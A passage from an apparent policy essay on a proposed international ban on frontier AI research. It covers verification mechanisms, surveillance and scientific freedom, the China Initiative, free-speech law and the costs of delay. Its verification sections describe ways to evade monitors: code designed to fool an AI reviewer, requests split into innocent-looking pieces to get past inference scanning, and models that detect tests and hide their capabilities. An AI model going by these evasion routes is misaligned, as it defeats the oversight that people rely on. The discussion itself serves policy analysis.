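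These reasons would matter less if chip limits also stopped people from inventing better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper for each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

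For example, the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Under MIRI's treaty, anyone could own sixteen H100s without monitoring, and these could repeat the experiments in less than two hours. A quarter of the innovations needed very few operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and a short test could show that they worked. But some of these tests needed a lot of hardware. The test of one method for dividing a model among many chips used the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

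These figures have clear limitations. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed the failures that came before them. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after the first stage of training, where much recent progress has come from. The sample includes papers from years when all experiments were smaller. Among innovations that needed a measurable number of operations, that number has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while hardware capacity has roughly doubled each year. If both trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, far above MIRI's limit.

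However, that trend describes what researchers used when they had plenty of chips, and they would probably manage with fewer if they had to. The study therefore supports MIRI's view that chip limits would not stop algorithmic progress. It also suggests that a research ban would be hard to enforce, because researchers could do much of the banned work with few enough chips to hide from inspectors.

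### What would end the ban

The treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving hard problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a single cautious project to build superintelligence under global monitoring. Governments might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Meeting all these conditions could take decades.

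Scher and colleagues present these conditions as open to debate, and the treaty's text contains no test for whether they have been met. Members would review the treaty every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend it, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A fixed end date would be arbitrary, since nobody knows how long the research will take. Still, two governments that expected the ban to end on different terms could easily quarrel over when to lift it.

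Some people who also want a slowdown think the ban would slow the safety research needed to end it. Safety researchers learn a lot by experimenting on capable models, and more capable AI could help them. These critics would rather let AI advance for as long as people can control it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the hardest alignment problems, and that systems capable enough to solve them may be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and using them generously would answer part of the objection.

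The ban could also end in failure. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to either let a rival's secret project finish first or abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

### Twenty-eight ways of checking

The draft gives little detail on how inspectors would detect forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms intended to fill this gap. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known AI company that breaks the rules, and a few rogue academics with modest resources.

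| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research from being built or spreading |

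Five of the 28, such as speeches by leaders telling officials to obey the treaty, would make cheating less likely without detecting it.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most useful ways to find covert projects. A whistleblower might give the treaty's officials or a member government the location of a hidden data centre, or the names of the people working there, through a confidential channel. Under MIRI's draft, informants and their families could get asylum. Scher would model rewards on the American financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. The scheme would need changing for a secret state project, because the government running it wouldn't pay fines. Members of the treaty could finance the rewards, but the government that lost its secrets might regard this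 as bribing its citizens to defect.

Interviews would reach people who don't come forward. Interviewers would ask former AI researchers what they had worked on since the ban and report to the treaty's governing body. To protect the researchers from mistreatment, their own governments might supervise the conversations. But a scientist in a secret project would be unlikely to confess in front of the government that runs it. United Nations inspectors had this problem in Iraq in early 2003, when many weapons scientists would not talk to them in private. Scher also mentions polygraphs, which the CIA uses on its staff, although scientists have not found them reliable for screening. Scher suggests treating the results only as a reason to investigate further.

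The former AI companies would be easier to watch, because inspectors would know where they were. These companies could still sell access to their existing models, so they would still employ programmers and own chips. An AI system would read all of their code, experiment records, and research documents, and look for anything resembling a new training method. It would report only possible violations to inspectors, so the companies' other secrets would stay private.

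Suppose the companies make a million changes to their code in a year, of which 100 are forbidden. An AI reviewer that flagged 95 percent of the forbidden changes and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would produce about 1,100 alarms, 95 of them real. People could check that many by hand. These numbers are invented, and the real difficulty is that cheaters would design code to fool the reviewer or keep the code on a machine the reviewer does not monitor. Inspectors would also need to know that the reviewer was not helping to hide something.

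Enforcers could also test each company's new models. If neither compute nor algorithms are supposed to improve, a model that suddenly does much better than its predecessors needs explaining. The jump would not prove a violation, because researchers can't predict precisely how capable a given training run will make a model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and might hide their capabilities.

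The review of training runs on declared chips is probably the cleverest mechanism on the list. If a small secret laboratory found a much better algorithm on a few hidden chips, it would normally still need a large data centre to build a powerful model, and nearly all of those would be monitored. Before each large run, the data centre's owner would submit the training code, and inspectors or an automated system would check that it used only known methods. The laboratory could therefore make little use of its discovery, even if nobody had noticed it, unless it had a large data centre of its own.

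Inspectors could also monitor inference, which means running a finished model. A program would scan users' requests and the model's answers for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already use such programs to catch people asking about biological weapons. But users can disguise a request by breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. It would also be much harder to prove to a foreign government that the program was scanning everything.

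Non-proliferation means keeping useful tools away from people who might cheat. For example, the treaty could limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score badly on tests of AI research. Inspectors would examine the data and test the model, though nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. These limits might have kept AI out of AI research if governments had started early enough. Since Claude already writes most of its own code, governments would now also have to stop existing models from spreading, which is difficult because a spy would need to copy only one file.

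### Researchers, chips and automation

A treaty's inspectors could keep track of the researchers only if there weren't too many. Scher and colleagues estimated the number from the credits of published models. Six of these credit lists, including those for GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, add up to 2,708 names. They estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, allowing for companies that publish no such list. Perhaps only hundreds of these people are critical. David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model.

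Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions know the basics. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier research. That number would be manageable, since 50 interviewers could see 20,000 researchers a year if each saw two a day for 200 days.

Most researchers would probably stop without any interview, since few people would risk prison to work on an algorithm and investors would leave the field. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. The ban could then achieve most of its purpose even if some people broke it. But Scher calls the figure speculative, and the remaining effort might include a government's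 best scientists working together.

His estimate of the people who matter also assumes that people do the research. Before automation, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it would have hardly any staff who might talk to inspectors. In his 2026 paper on how governments could lose control of AI, Barnett writes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. Scher sees one advantage in automation, since inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without violating anybody's rights.

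Scher and colleagues wrote in the notes to their draft treaty that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so people could be allowed to keep running them. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with little human supervision. A government that adopted the draft today would have to monitor how people used existing models or forbid the strongest ones, which would make the treaty more expensive and much more intrusive.

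Chips are also the main problem for inspectors. Large experiments are fairly easy to spot, and they matter because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. But Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, and he considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

Some of the necessary tools are available now. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of dozens of measures. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking key researchers or protecting whistleblowers. They thought that defining the forbidden research and monitoring researchers' computers would take significant work, and that automated auditors lacked even a working prototype. The grade for automated auditors may be out of date, since many programmers now use AI to check their code, though for bugs rather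 than treaty violations.

Scher remains uncertain how easily governments could verify a ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. The optimistic ones mostly concern declared companies and human researchers, while the pessimistic ones concern hidden chips and automated research. As AI takes over more of the work, the pessimistic reasons should count for more. (He also warns that a bad government could use some of the mechanisms for repression.)

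### Defining forbidden research

Nobody can enforce a ban without first saying what it covers. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) lists among the basic problems how a law would define AGI or an attempt to write one. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that some proposals make a serious mistake by forbidding whatever could lead to human extinction. Courts could not confirm that a system met this definition until it had caused extinction, and by then no courts would exist. She wants clear limits on the earlier steps, as in nuclear treaties.

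MIRI's draft mostly avoids this mistake. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but it also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove what the system could do. The training limits therefore provide the clarity Hernandez wants.

The research rules are much vaguer, because they depend on words like "significantly" and "dramatically" and on guesses about where an idea will lead. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, which sounds like the kind of specific application that the draft would permit. The effects of safety research can be hard to predict too. Researchers concerned about alignment helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which later helped make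 ChatGPT a commercial success. The transformer and this method were two of the most important advances in the field, and a lenient reviewer would have missed them, though a strict one might have stopped both.

In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. His paper on verification leaves it to others to decide what to forbid. This omission matters because most of the mechanisms depend on that decision. An automated code reviewer needs criteria for what to flag, and a whistleblower needs to know that a colleague's project is illegal.

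The draft's best answer is a list of approved methods for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would only have to check whether a new method was on the list, not judge whether it was dangerous. Developers would have to wait for permission to use harmless improvements, but this annoyance would probably be tolerable for a few large runs. However, the list would not cover small experiments, and Barnett's figures suggest that many good ideas start there.

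A narrower ban might be easier to define. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research group LawAI, proposes that China agree to ban recursive self-improvement as part of a joint slowdown, and that the United States give China equal access to the world's chips in return. LawAI accepts that China could then catch up or even take the lead. Such a deal would not affect most human researchers, but inspectors would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement. At a company where AI already writes most of the code, ordinary work might count.

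## Surveillance, scientific freedom and abuse of power

Anyone enforcing a research ban has to watch scientists as well as chips. Under MIRI's plans, inspectors would interview researchers, an AI would read their code, and their colleagues could earn rewards for informing on them. A government could also use these powers against people who had nothing to do with dangerous AI. Writers in and around the movement have thought about this problem for years, and some of their ideas went much further than MIRI's proposals.

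### The machine inspector, the nanny and the freedom tag

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote "Racing to the Precipice", considered around 2010 how AI might help enforce a treaty against dangerous AI. Software could search the recordings from a mass surveillance system for signs of a secret project. Machines could also inspect everything in a laboratory and report only whether it had broken the treaty, whereas a human inspector would learn the laboratory's secrets. Shulman was exploring what would make arms control easier or harder, not recommending mass surveillance.

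Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who eventually wants to build superintelligence. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He hoped that by then people would know how to create superintelligence safely.

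Goertzel reluctantly concluded that trying to build the nanny was "probably a good idea", though he agreed that it was odious and said he wasn't issuing a call to arms. In the abstract of his journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he is more cautious and explores the nanny as one plausible way in which superintelligence might not arrive.

Some of Goertzel's answers to critics are not reassuring. One critic worried that the builders would secretly program the nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would have a reason not to, because other people might then torture them for the password. He also suggested an open, international and democratic project. He answered only "Oops" when another critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken over.

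The best-known of these ideas is the "freedom tag" in Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world. Everybody would wear a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" could question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

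Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian name and wrote that his paper offered "no judgment" on whether the arguments for such a system outweighed those against it. He warned that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who wanted to switch it on. Still, he thought the possibility of a black ball was a reason to strengthen surveillance, and that building the system in advance might be worth the risk of tyranny. He would begin with milder measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

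Tegmark described twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarises for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "1984", a surveillance state run by people bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently prevents superintelligence. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI prevents any other superintelligence from being created. Tegmark recommended neither. He wrote that all twelve futures had objectionable elements and that his friends and colleagues couldn't agree on any of them.

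MIRI's treaty uncomfortably resembles "1984" because its research ban has no expiry date. However, MIRI doesn't intend the ban to be permanent and would not put the whole population under surveillance.

### Liberty, science and power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, wrote the fullest attack on these ideas, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He says that Bostrom admits the dangers of mass surveillance but suggests it is worth the sacrifice. He cites Futurism's news story *Big Brother*, which likewise describes Bostrom as suggesting that the world "lean into" mass surveillance. This reading goes beyond what Bostrom wrote, but Thierer's objections don't depend on it. He and other critics have separate worries about liberty, science and power.

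Thierer objects on grounds of liberty that a worldwide system for watching computers might not prevent the catastrophe, but would let states control what people say and where they go. Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that people who think everything they do is recorded may become bland and conventional.

The strength of this objection depends on who is under surveillance. A government learns almost nothing about anybody's private life from a register of large chip clusters. Enforcing a research ban is more intrusive. Scher's list of mechanisms includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where they can't bring their own phones, and intelligence officers who question people close to them. If inspectors watched 20,000 researchers, they would be watching one in 400,000 people worldwide,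 rather than everybody as in Bostrom's scenario, but nearly all of those researchers would be innocent.

Screening them could do harm even if nobody abused it. In 2003 the National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Even if a failed test led only to an investigation, as Scher intends, the investigation could damage a career.

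Thierer objects that the same basic research leads to both good and bad uses, so monitors would have to consider every possible use of a scientist's work. He argues that some scientists would then drop useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets or angering officials. He says this chilling effect would be "very real", but he gives no measurements of it.

Thierer asks who would set up, pay for and run a global monitoring system. He doubts that the United Nations could persuade every government to let it watch their laboratories, and expects rogue states to cheat. These are good reasons to think the system would be incomplete, but it would be more worrying if it worked and the wrong people controlled it. Bostrom writes that if a bad ideology captured a world government, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He also says that one dominant superpower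 imposing its will on everybody would be good enough for dealing with black balls.

Later critics focus on this danger. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that licensing and surveillance of AI models would put the technology in the hands of a few companies and governments, which could use it to dominate everyone else. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that a would-be world ruler could gain power by talking constantly about existential risk. Thiel is an odd person to make this argument, since he was an early donor to MIRI and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police and intelligence agencies. Still, his argument has precedent, since frightened people have often given governments emergency powers that outlasted the emergency.

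### The China Initiative

The best recent evidence of what security policing does to scientists comes from the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* reports that by June 2020 the FBI director was speaking of more than 2,000 active investigations linked to the Chinese government. There were far fewer prosecutions. AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn* cites a December 2021 count of at least 150 defendants in 77 cases.

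Some of the alleged spying was real. *Department of Justice China-Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020), a list that Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee compiled to show the initiative's value, includes the theft of trade secrets from General Electric. A jury later convicted a former GE engineer of conspiring to commit economic espionage.

The cases against academics were much weaker. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had indicted some 20 academics in three years but had formally accused only one of stealing secrets. By then, only four had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Most of the charges concerned grant fraud, tax forms, or failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argue that prosecutors were treating employment and administrative matters as crimes. They discuss three of the cases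 below, and *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) describes Chen's.

| Scientist | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaoxing Xi, Temple University (2015, before the initiative) | Sharing the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films | Prosecutors dropped the case after experts explained that he had shared a different device |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hiding his links with a Chinese university while working on NASA grants | Mistrial, then acquittal in 2021 |
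| Gang Chen, MIT | Failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications | A court dismissed the charges in January 2022, at the prosecutors' request |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a post at a Chinese university | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022, and judges had overturned all four by 2024 |

Hu was the first of the accused academics to go to trial. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* reports that critics, including the judge, attacked the prosecution for relying on false evidence. FBI agents had followed Hu and his son for nearly two years. The university dismissed him after his arrest and reinstated him only after his acquittal.

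Two studies by the lawyer Andrew Kim suggest that suspicion fell more heavily on people of Chinese heritage. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* used court records to classify, by name, defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. People with Chinese names made up 17 percent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. His later study, reported by MIT Technology Review, covered cases from 1996 to 2020 and found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be defendants, but significantly less likely to be convicted.

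The rise in the share of defendants doesn't prove discrimination, because Chinese spying may have increased too. The lower conviction rate is stronger evidence, because one would expect similar rates if prosecutors had demanded equally good evidence against everyone. But some defendants were in China, where American courts couldn't try them, and this could explain part of the difference.

The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official who reviewed it said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but that the initiative had created a harmful impression of bias.

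### Fear and departures

Far more scientists feared government surveillance than were charged by prosecutors. In the summer of 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona, working with the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 American universities. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. About 42 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt that the government had racially profiled them, compared with 9 percent of the others. The survey included both groups, so general unease about the government can't explain the gap.

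Yu Xie and colleagues published a second survey in 2023, of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. The researchers recruited people through a scholars' association that campaigned against the initiative, so worried academics were probably more likely to answer. The survey also ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when Chen's case was in the news.

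Xie and colleagues also tracked departures, using the addresses that scientists gave on their papers. In 2010, about 900 scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions for other countries, 48 percent of them for China. In 2021, about 2,600 left, 67 percent of them for China. That means moves to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,750. The increase was faster after 2018, but it began years before the initiative. China was also offering better salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. The initiative probably drove some scientists away, but these figures don't show how many.

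The losses could be especially serious in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. A security programme that drove these people out would weaken American AI research, including research on safety, and strengthen China's.

These findings are weak evidence against chip registers or company audits. The China Initiative was a campaign of criminal prosecution organised around one foreign country, whereas asking five or ten companies to report their training runs and incidents is much more like ordinary industrial regulation. No scientist would face prison for filling in a form badly unless the law was very badly written.

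They are much better evidence against the harsher parts of a research ban. Interviews, informants, sting operations and vague criminal offences would put individual scientists under suspicion, as the initiative did. Officials would also be under pressure to produce results, and the easiest people to catch are those who made paperwork mistakes. Officials still sort people by nationality, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

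### Bernstein and the right to publish

The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech gives American scientists some protection. The most relevant case began in the early 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, because export rules classed strong encryption as a weapon.

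Bernstein sued in 1995. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, not what Bernstein wanted to say. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, much like mathematics or a musical score. An appeals court agreed in *Bernstein v. United States* in 1999, by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules, by then run by the Commerce Department, were a "prior restraint", meaning they let officials stop speech before anybody heard it. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions.

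The victory was only partial. The appeals court ruled on cryptographic source code, not on all software. It later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. The ruling therefore isn't binding. Another appeals court found in 2000 that source code is protected speech, while a third ruled in 2001, in a case about a program for copying DVDs, that the government may restrict code because of what it does. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

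MIRI's draft would forbid people to publish or teach banned research, and this is probably the part most vulnerable in an American court. Signing a treaty wouldn't help, because the Supreme Court has said since 1957 that treaties can't override constitutional rights. The government could compare superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, since a judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*'s article about how the bomb worked. But it would have to convince a court that publication threatened serious and fairly immediate harm, which is difficult when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

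A limit on training runs would be easier to defend, since using 100,000 chips is more an act than a statement. Model weights are somewhere between the two. They are a kind of text, but nobody can read them, so they communicate far less to people than Snuffle did.

Even reporting requirements can raise free-speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain their policies on subjects such as hate speech, because it forced them to give opinions on controversial questions. An AI company might object on the same grounds to publishing its views on catastrophic risk, but it would have a weaker case against confidentially reporting how many chips it used.

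*Bernstein* also implies that a review board is more likely to survive in court if it has narrow written criteria, a short deadline and quick review by a judge, and if the government has to prove the danger.

### Safeguards and their limits

Supporters of monitoring have four main replies to these objections. One is that machines could do the monitoring, as in Scher's automated code review, which could also cover employees' activity on their work computers. This is a modern version of Shulman's machine inspector, and it would protect trade secrets and private messages fairly well.

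It would do less for science, because a researcher who doesn't trust the software, or doesn't know what it flags, may still avoid an unusual idea. Removing names from the data is also a weaker protection than it sounds. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan, later a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify people in Netflix's anonymized film ratings. They could nearly always do this if they knew a person's ratings of eight films and roughly when the person gave them, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Whoever controls the inspecting software can also change what it looks for, for example from new training methods to criticism of the government.

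Another reply is that the monitoring would be narrow. Scher and colleagues describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted, and Bostrom wants monitors to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This answers much of the concern about liberty, since most people would never deal with an inspector. But the China Initiative also began with a fairly narrow aim, and its prosecutors went on to charge academics over disclosure forms. A law could prevent some of that expansion by forbidding officials to use what they find for anything except the listed offences. It would still need a clear definition of dangerous research, which MIRI doesn't yet have.

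A third safeguard is to divide control. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", under which several independent bodies must agree before a surveillance system operates, and each official sees only the information that the job requires. Suppose each of five bodies has a 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse the system. If they are independent, the chance that all five would be willing to abuse it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If one president appoints the heads of all five, the chance could be close to 10 percent. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone could achieve such a design in practice.

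MIRI's treaty divides control between the United States and China, so neither could easily use the inspectors against the other. That does little to protect a scientist whose own government wants to silence her. Her government could call her work restricted research, and the other government would have no strong reason to object. Scher suggests that an international judge approve searches, but the host country would have to consent to the judge's appointment. He also warns that well-meaning officials could damage permitted work by enforcing the rules badly.

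MIRI's last reply is that the risk of authoritarianism is greater without a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argue that without it, AI could give a few people extreme power through mass surveillance, propaganda and automated policing. If superintelligence escaped human control, nobody would have any political freedom left.

There is some evidence for the first part of this argument. In February 2026 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its ban on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Governments evidently don't need a treaty on AI safety to become interested in AI surveillance. But the dispute is also a reason for distrust, because the government that wanted those limits removed would be one of the treaty's two chief enforcers.

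The comparison also depends on how likely superintelligence is. A substantial risk of repression may be worth accepting for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks nobody could control it. Someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting that risk now for little benefit. MIRI doesn't estimate either risk, so its claim is a judgment, and doesn't make the inspectors any less dangerous. The claim seems strong enough to justify monitoring a few companies and their chips, where abuse would do limited harm. But I don't think it justifies stings, polygraphs and secret files on thousands of scientists, at least until somebody can say clearly what those scientists are forbidden to do.

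## The costs of slowing AI research

Monitoring AI research doesn't have to slow it down. But by 2026, many supporters of monitoring wanted it partly so that governments could slow AI down later, an aim Russell and Tegmark had denied in 2015. Anyone who thought a slowdown would be harmful therefore had a reason to oppose monitoring too.

The AI companies did a lot to connect the two. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the world might have to "pace" AI to give society time to adapt.

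### The letter and the lawmakers

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter of a few sentences. They wrote that AI could make the future much better, but that nobody can guarantee this. According to the letter, the leading companies believe they may soon automate AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* says society may therefore need a way to "buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. It adds that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

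The signers asked the American government to back international work on technical tools and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to pause now. They described this, their only request, as building on existing work to monitor new models.

This allowed people with quite different views to sign. Mowshowitz collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences. Dean Ball, who had complained in 2025 that the call to prohibit superintelligence lacked details, by then worked at OpenAI and also signed. He didn't know whether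 a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers on the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, according to Willison (2026). A count that Mowshowitz quotes from the first evening found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. These were about 10, 3 and 2 percent of the companies' staff, judging by LinkedIn. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the average employee thinks, but better evidence of what the leaders think, since the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with his chief scientist, saying on the day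 the letter appeared that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought that too many people would have declined to sign a stronger letter.

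On 3 September, five state legislators called on the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify compliance. The legislators, who had led the work on the New York, California and Illinois laws, did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

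Nine days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. But agreeing on a slower pace is much harder than endorsing one. In early December, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating what the companies should measure.

### Lives lost to delay

The most serious argument against slowing AI is that advanced AI might cure diseases, and perhaps ageing itself, so a delay could lead to the deaths of people it would have saved.

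Bostrom has written on both sides of this question. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated what humanity loses by delaying space colonisation. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations, it would lose about 10^29 per second.

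Bostrom concluded that someone who gives future people equal weight should care far more about whether humanity survives than about how quickly it advances, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, one percent of that is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years.

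He made an exception for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, which gives no weight to bringing new people into existence. They have to balance safety against speed, because the people alive today will grow old and die while they wait.

A rough calculation shows how the balance works for people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by

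60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

If an extra year of safety work reduced the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, the delay would save 82 million lives in expectation and lose 60 million, so it would be worthwhile. If the risk fell only to 9.5 percent, the delay would not be worthwhile, because it would save only 41 million lives in expectation.

The assumption that AI would immediately end all deaths is generous, since it includes deaths from car crashes, wars, and diseases in villages without a clinic. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, a short delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. The calculation also counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as that of a child, which is hard to justify unless AI would make old people young again. It leaves out economic growth, suffering, disasters short of extinction and, most importantly,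 future generations. By Bostrom's reckoning in 2003, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The cost depends on how long the delay is. A reporting requirement that delayed AI by one day would need to reduce the risk by only 0.002 points to offset the delay, even on the generous assumption.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the person-affecting view in more detail. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison many people make.

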